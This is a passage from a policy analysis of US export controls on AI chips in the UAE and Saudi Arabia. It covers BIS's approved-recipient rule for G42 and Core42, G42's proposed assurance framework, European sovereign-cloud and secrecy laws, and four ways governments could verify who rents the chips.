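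Approval doesn't override BIS's controls on particular uses and users, so Core42 would still need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. But a UAE ministry could normally pass its chips to the armed forces without a licence, because both are approved recipients, and BIS might never hear of the change in use.

The condition that all end users must be on the list may not apply to tenants. US export regulations define an end user as someone abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods. A startup in Dubai that rents 500 chips from Core42 uses them but never receives them, so it probably isn't an end user. If it were, Core42 could rent licence-free chips only to ministries and a handful of American companies, and its approval would have little commercial value. On the more likely reading, BIS approves Core42 and lets it choose its ordinary tenants.

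BIS expects the July rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year across all goods. When a company applies for a licence, BIS can attach conditions, such as regular reports on tenants or access for an auditor. If the company is listed, BIS can't use a licence to set these conditions before the chips ship, and has to rely on the threat of removing it from the list.

The April 2027 deadline, 270 days after the rule took effect, gives BIS more leverage over G42 and Core42. BIS wrote that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply for approval like anyone else. The July text doesn't explain what becoming a US company involves. US officials could more easily question and fine an American parent, but the buildings and most of the staff would still be under UAE law, and the owners could be the same people. Missing the deadline wouldn't remove chips that had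 already arrived, so the two companies have a reason to import as many as they can before April.

### Who runs what in the Gulf

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The Public Investment Fund, the Saudi state's main investment vehicle, launched Humain in May 2025 to build data centers and develop AI models. The July rule did not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still depends on licences.

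The department said both companies would have to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements. It did not publish them, and US law generally keeps the contents of licence applications confidential. Outsiders therefore don't know whether Humain has to name its tenants or only to confirm that the chips are in place. The difference matters because Humain could exceed the 12 million TPP limit by renting less than 1% of its chips to Chinese companies. At a cautious 40,000 TPP per chip, its 35,000 chips have 1.4 billion TPP.

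American cloud companies had obtained licences earlier. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE and had received licences for 60,400 more. It said it had to meet strict cybersecurity and national security conditions, again without publishing the terms. Since July it has been on the approved list, so new shipments to its UAE sites don't need a licence.

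The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus is a 1-gigawatt project called Stargate UAE. According to the partners' May 2025 announcement, G42 builds it, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it.

| Arrangement | Who holds the chips | Who runs the control software and screens tenants | What the US government gets | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | Microsoft | Microsoft | Reports under earlier licences, contents unknown | Number of chips licensed |
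| Stargate UAE | Not stated in the 2025 announcement | OpenAI and Oracle, as planned | No tenant reports in the July rule | Partners and planned power |
| G42's own cloud | G42 | Core42 | Reports under the 2025 authorization; a promised view of chips and their use | Maximum purchase under that authorization; outline of the plan |
| UAE ministries | The ministry or its supplier | The ministry or its supplier | No tenant reports in the July rule | Little beyond the approval |
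| Humain | Humain | Humain, unless an American partner runs the site | Reports under its licence, contents unknown | Maximum purchase in 2025 |

At Stargate UAE, US officials could order Oracle to produce its tenant list without asking Abu Dhabi. They would have to ask G42 about the tenants of its own cloud, and G42 is unlikely to answer against the UAE government's wishes because its chairman is the country's national security adviser.

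The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) says that G42 allegedly has a history of transferring technology to China, and that the head of BIS considers the bureau's enforcement staff too small. G42 announced in 2023 and 2024 that it was removing Chinese equipment and had sold its Chinese investments. Both the allegation and the announcements concern the company's past, whereas a verifier would want to know which tenants are using the machines now.

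### G42's assurance framework

In February 2026, G42 announced what it calls an Assurance Compute Framework. It linked the framework to Pax Silica, a US-led partnership of countries that want to secure the supply chain for AI, from raw materials to data centers. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) argues that such coalitions will increasingly depend on verifiable assurance across their computing systems. Alvarez & Marsal is a consultancy with a commercial interest in this kind of work, but the argument is reasonable, because partners who share chips need some way to know what happens to those chips.

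G42 has stated only an "intent to develop and implement" the framework. The framework would provide continuous information about the location, control and authorized use of advanced American chips in G42's data centers. The chips would run inside a secure area called the Regulated Technology Environment, which G42 says it developed under the guidance of both governments. The environment's safeguards include screened staff, restricted access, continuous logging and separation between users.

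G42 also plans "token-level tracking" of how its clusters are used, but doesn't define the term. A token could be a fragment of text that a language model processes or generates, or a digital credential that permits a job to run.

If G42 uses "tokens" to mean fragments of text, the count would be hard to interpret without knowing the size of the model. Generating a billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^20 operations with a 70-billion-parameter model, but a tenth of that with a 7-billion-parameter model. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as generating text, and a climate simulation uses no tokens at all. If G42 means credentials, they would be more useful to a verifier, because G42 could tie each one to a tenant and refuse to run any job without one. But G42 would issue the credentials itself, so a false name recorded at issuance would carry through to every later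 record.

The announcement names no independent party to check any of this. G42 promises "structured engagement channels" with the authorities, which could mean direct access to the logs or a meeting twice a year. The announcement includes no starting date, no sample report and no right for an outsider to pick chips at random to check. Without those, US officials would see only what G42's software displayed. That is still self-reporting by the operator, even if cryptography shows that nobody altered the figures afterward.

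American officials welcomed the plan. Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state for economic affairs, called it a pilot when he testified to a House committee the day after the announcement (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). That description seems right. A pilot could show whether G42 is willing to share useful data, but so far the public has seen only the company's list of aims.

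BTW Media's *G42 and the Proof Burden of Sovereign AI Workloads* suggests that G42's customers should ask for separate statements of what G42, Core42, Microsoft and the customers themselves are responsible for, backed by lists of administrators, service logs, and records of who created the encryption keys and who can access the system to provide support. A foreign verifier would want nearly the same documents. If Microsoft ran part of the service, its administrators' logs could also help check Core42's, since the two companies answer to different governments.

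### Clouds designed to keep foreigners out

European governments mostly use the term sovereign AI for computing shielded from foreign access, even if American companies supply the technology. Their main worry is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires providers subject to American law to hand over data they control when they receive a valid order, wherever the data is stored. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told a French senator under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement.

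Providers respond by moving three things out of foreign reach:

- The encryption keys. If only the customer holds them, the provider can hand over stored files but not their meaning.
- The staff. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, relies on EU residents to operate it.
- The logs. Amazon's system also does its own billing and metering in Europe, separately from the company's other regions.

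Ownership can matter as much as any of these factors. France's strictest security label, SecNumCloud, caps each non-EU shareholder's stake in a provider at 24% and their combined stake at 39%. The French companies Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, a provider that sells Microsoft's cloud software running on Bleu's own machines. A US court could order Microsoft to produce what it holds, but Bleu's tenant records belong to a French company.

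Among these protections, local control of the billing records affects verification much more than customer-held keys do, because those records show who rented how many chips. The keys hide files, which someone enforcing the 12 million TPP limit has little need to read.

G42 (2026) announced a "Digital Embassies" plan that would let other countries rent AI computing abroad while their own laws continued to govern their data and systems. Agreements between governments would set the legal terms, and Core42 would run the software that controls access and keeps audit records.

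Suppose a Central Asian government rents 10,000 chips in Abu Dhabi this way and lets local companies use them. One of those companies, which uses 1,000 H100s, has a Chinese parent. G42's tenant list would look harmless because it would show the government as the customer, not the company. The company's records are under the Central Asian country's law, the building is under UAE law, and the chips are under US export controls. All three governments would have some claim to decide whether BIS may see the company's name.

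### When one government's demand meets another's secrecy law

Chip sellers must find out how a data center checks its customers, and must be able to pass what they learn to a foreign government. This conflicts directly with the purpose of a sovereign cloud, whose customers chose it so that foreign governments wouldn't learn about them.

The conflict may be narrower than it appears. In the passage that Holland & Knight quote, BIS asks for information about the data center's checks, including "whether any data center customers" have Chinese owners or controllers. A French cloud might satisfy this by describing how it traces ownership and stating how many chips, if any, companies with Chinese parents use. It might not have to name its other customers, such as French hospitals and ministries. It's unclear whether BIS will accept such an answer, because it hasn't published how much information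 is "sufficient".

European data protection law is a smaller obstacle to verification than operators sometimes suggest. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects information about people, so it covers the names and birth dates of a tenant's owners but not the number of chips a company rents. Under Article 48, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data has no force in the EU unless it is based on an international agreement, though the provider may still transfer the data if it has another legal ground.

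Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU when access would conflict with EU or national law. The requirement could cover tenant logs, at least where a national secrecy law protects them.

Blocking laws forbid companies to comply with certain foreign demands. The EU's blocking statute covers only listed American laws, mainly sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and the list doesn't include chip controls. A broader French law from 1968 bars people from passing on commercial or technical information for use as evidence in foreign proceedings, unless a treaty allows it. Ordinary answers to a chip supplier's questions are probably not evidence in that sense, but files that BIS demands for an investigation could be. The US Supreme Court decided in 1987 that American courts can order such evidence despite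 the French law, so a company may be unable to comply with both countries' laws.

China's Data Security Law is stricter still, because organizations in China need official approval to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement. This can stop a check on a data center in another country. If an operator in Dubai asks a tenant's parent in Shanghai for its shareholder records, and says BIS may want them, the parent can reply that it isn't allowed to send them. Even if the reply is honest, the operator still can't tell who controls its tenant.

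Limiting what the chip seller sees can reduce some of these conflicts. A European auditor could examine all the ownership records and send the seller a signed statement giving only the total TPP that Chinese-controlled companies rent, so no personal data would leave the EU. The seller would have to trust the auditor, and the auditor would need the right to read every tenant's file, including those of government agencies. A hospital would probably agree to that, but a defense ministry with a secret project might not, because even the fact that it is a tenant may be secret.

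### Four possible settlements

Governments can settle how much a verifier sees in several ways. Each reveals something different, and each depends on trust in different people.

| Settlement | What the supplier state learns | What can stay hidden | Who must trust whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign company operates the site | Each tenant's name, chips and hours | Tenants' code; areas the company doesn't run | The host trusts the company and its government; the supplier trusts the company to report its own customers |
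| Joint inspection | Whatever both sides agreed to open | Most activity between visits | The host trusts the visitors not to spy; the supplier trusts that it saw the real records |
| A local regulator reports totals | Chips imported and power used | Tenants and uses | The supplier trusts the regulator |
| Mutual attestation | Answers to questions that both sides chose | Everything else | Both trust the hardware and whoever holds its keys |

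Having an American company operate the data center gives the United States the most information for the least effort, and Stargate UAE already follows this model. But it also makes the host depend on a foreign company that the US government can order to hand over records or stop service. The arrangement is weaker if most of the company's local income comes from the host government. The host can also keep its own sensitive work on other machines, as the separate cloud for secret workloads suggests the UAE will.

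Joint inspection has a good precedent. Since the early 1990s, an agency shared by Brazil and Argentina has sent each country's inspectors to the other's nuclear plants. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country can cover sensitive equipment during some inspections if it finds another way to answer the inspectors' questions. In a data center, the host could hide tenants' files and job names but show inspectors the chip serial numbers, server power readings and the ownership file of any tenant they picked at random. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. If states are willing to let inspectors in, inspection is therefore the most practical choice when they distrust each other's hardware.

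A regulator's totals are much easier for a host to accept. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Those two figures could expose a site that imported 10,000 chips but uses enough electricity for only 4,000. They wouldn't show that an operator had replaced a local bank with a Chinese company on the same 5,000 chips, because imports wouldn't change and power use might hardly change. A third figure, the TPP rented to foreign-controlled companies, broken down by the ultimate parent's country, would help a great deal, though the supplier would still have to trust the regulator's totals.

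With mutual attestation, both governments approve a program that reads the records or checks the work, and protected hardware signs the result. Neither side sees the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar use of protected hardware for testing AI models, where only code that both parties have approved can run. In theory this is the best settlement, but it is also the hardest to use soon, because a state might break into current chips or distrust Nvidia's keys.

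A host and a supplier can combine these. For example, the UAE could let an American company run most of the campus and reserve a closed section for secret government work, with an agreed number of chips and a metered power supply. The size of the closed section would matter more than any other term. At 5% of the finished campus, it could hold about 167,000 H100s, or 220 times the 12 million TPP limit. The United States would have to accept that it couldn't check any of those chips, or insist on a section far smaller than 5%.

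### The two states' cases

A host state that spends billions on American chips also depends on the United States for firmware, spare parts and permission for the next shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change the terms by editing a list, as the expiry date for G42 and Core42 shows. BIS has also warned that it may downgrade the export-control status of countries that tolerate evasion of the remote access rule, which could undo the upgrade the UAE received in July. A government that runs hospitals and tax offices on a system this dependent on the United States has good reason to keep its own staff in control of it.

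The fear of espionage is reasonable too. An inspector who sees which ministry has 5,000 chips, and when they are busy, learns something about that ministry's plans without reading any of its files. The verifier could promise to use this information only for export control, but the host would find that hard to check, so the verifier would be asking for trust that it doesn't extend to the host.

Host states can also point to unequal duties. A Chinese company can rent any number of chips in Virginia without a licence, while the same rental in Abu Dhabi needs a licence if it exceeds 12 million TPP. The UAE list sets an expiry date for its two local companies but not for its eight American ones. The United States doesn't offer Emirati inspectors access to its own data centers.

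The supplier state can answer that its chips are unusually dangerous if they reach the wrong users. In its statement on the November rule, BIS says it aims to promote American technology for legitimate commercial use while preventing uses that threaten US national security. A host that wants the chips but rejects every check is asking the seller to accept that risk with only the host's word as assurance. No government sells fighter jets that way, and a buyer who finds the conditions too strict can decline to buy.

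The United States has the most leverage before a shipment, when it can refuse to sell. Afterward, the host has the chips for years and can quickly change their use, while the supplier can only threaten to withhold the next generation. That threat is weak against a state that already has enough chips for its purpose. The supplier therefore has to ask for inspection rights and tenant reports before the chips leave. This applies even to a host with a clean record, because its government or alliances may change during the life of the hardware.

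Both cases are strong where they rest on differences the two states can't reverse, since the host can't make its own chips and the supplier can't take its chips back. The United States could, however, remove much of the complaint about unequal duties by requiring American data centers to report large Chinese tenants on the same terms it sets abroad. This would add some paperwork for American providers, but a Gulf government would then find it harder to call the same report an insult to its sovereignty.
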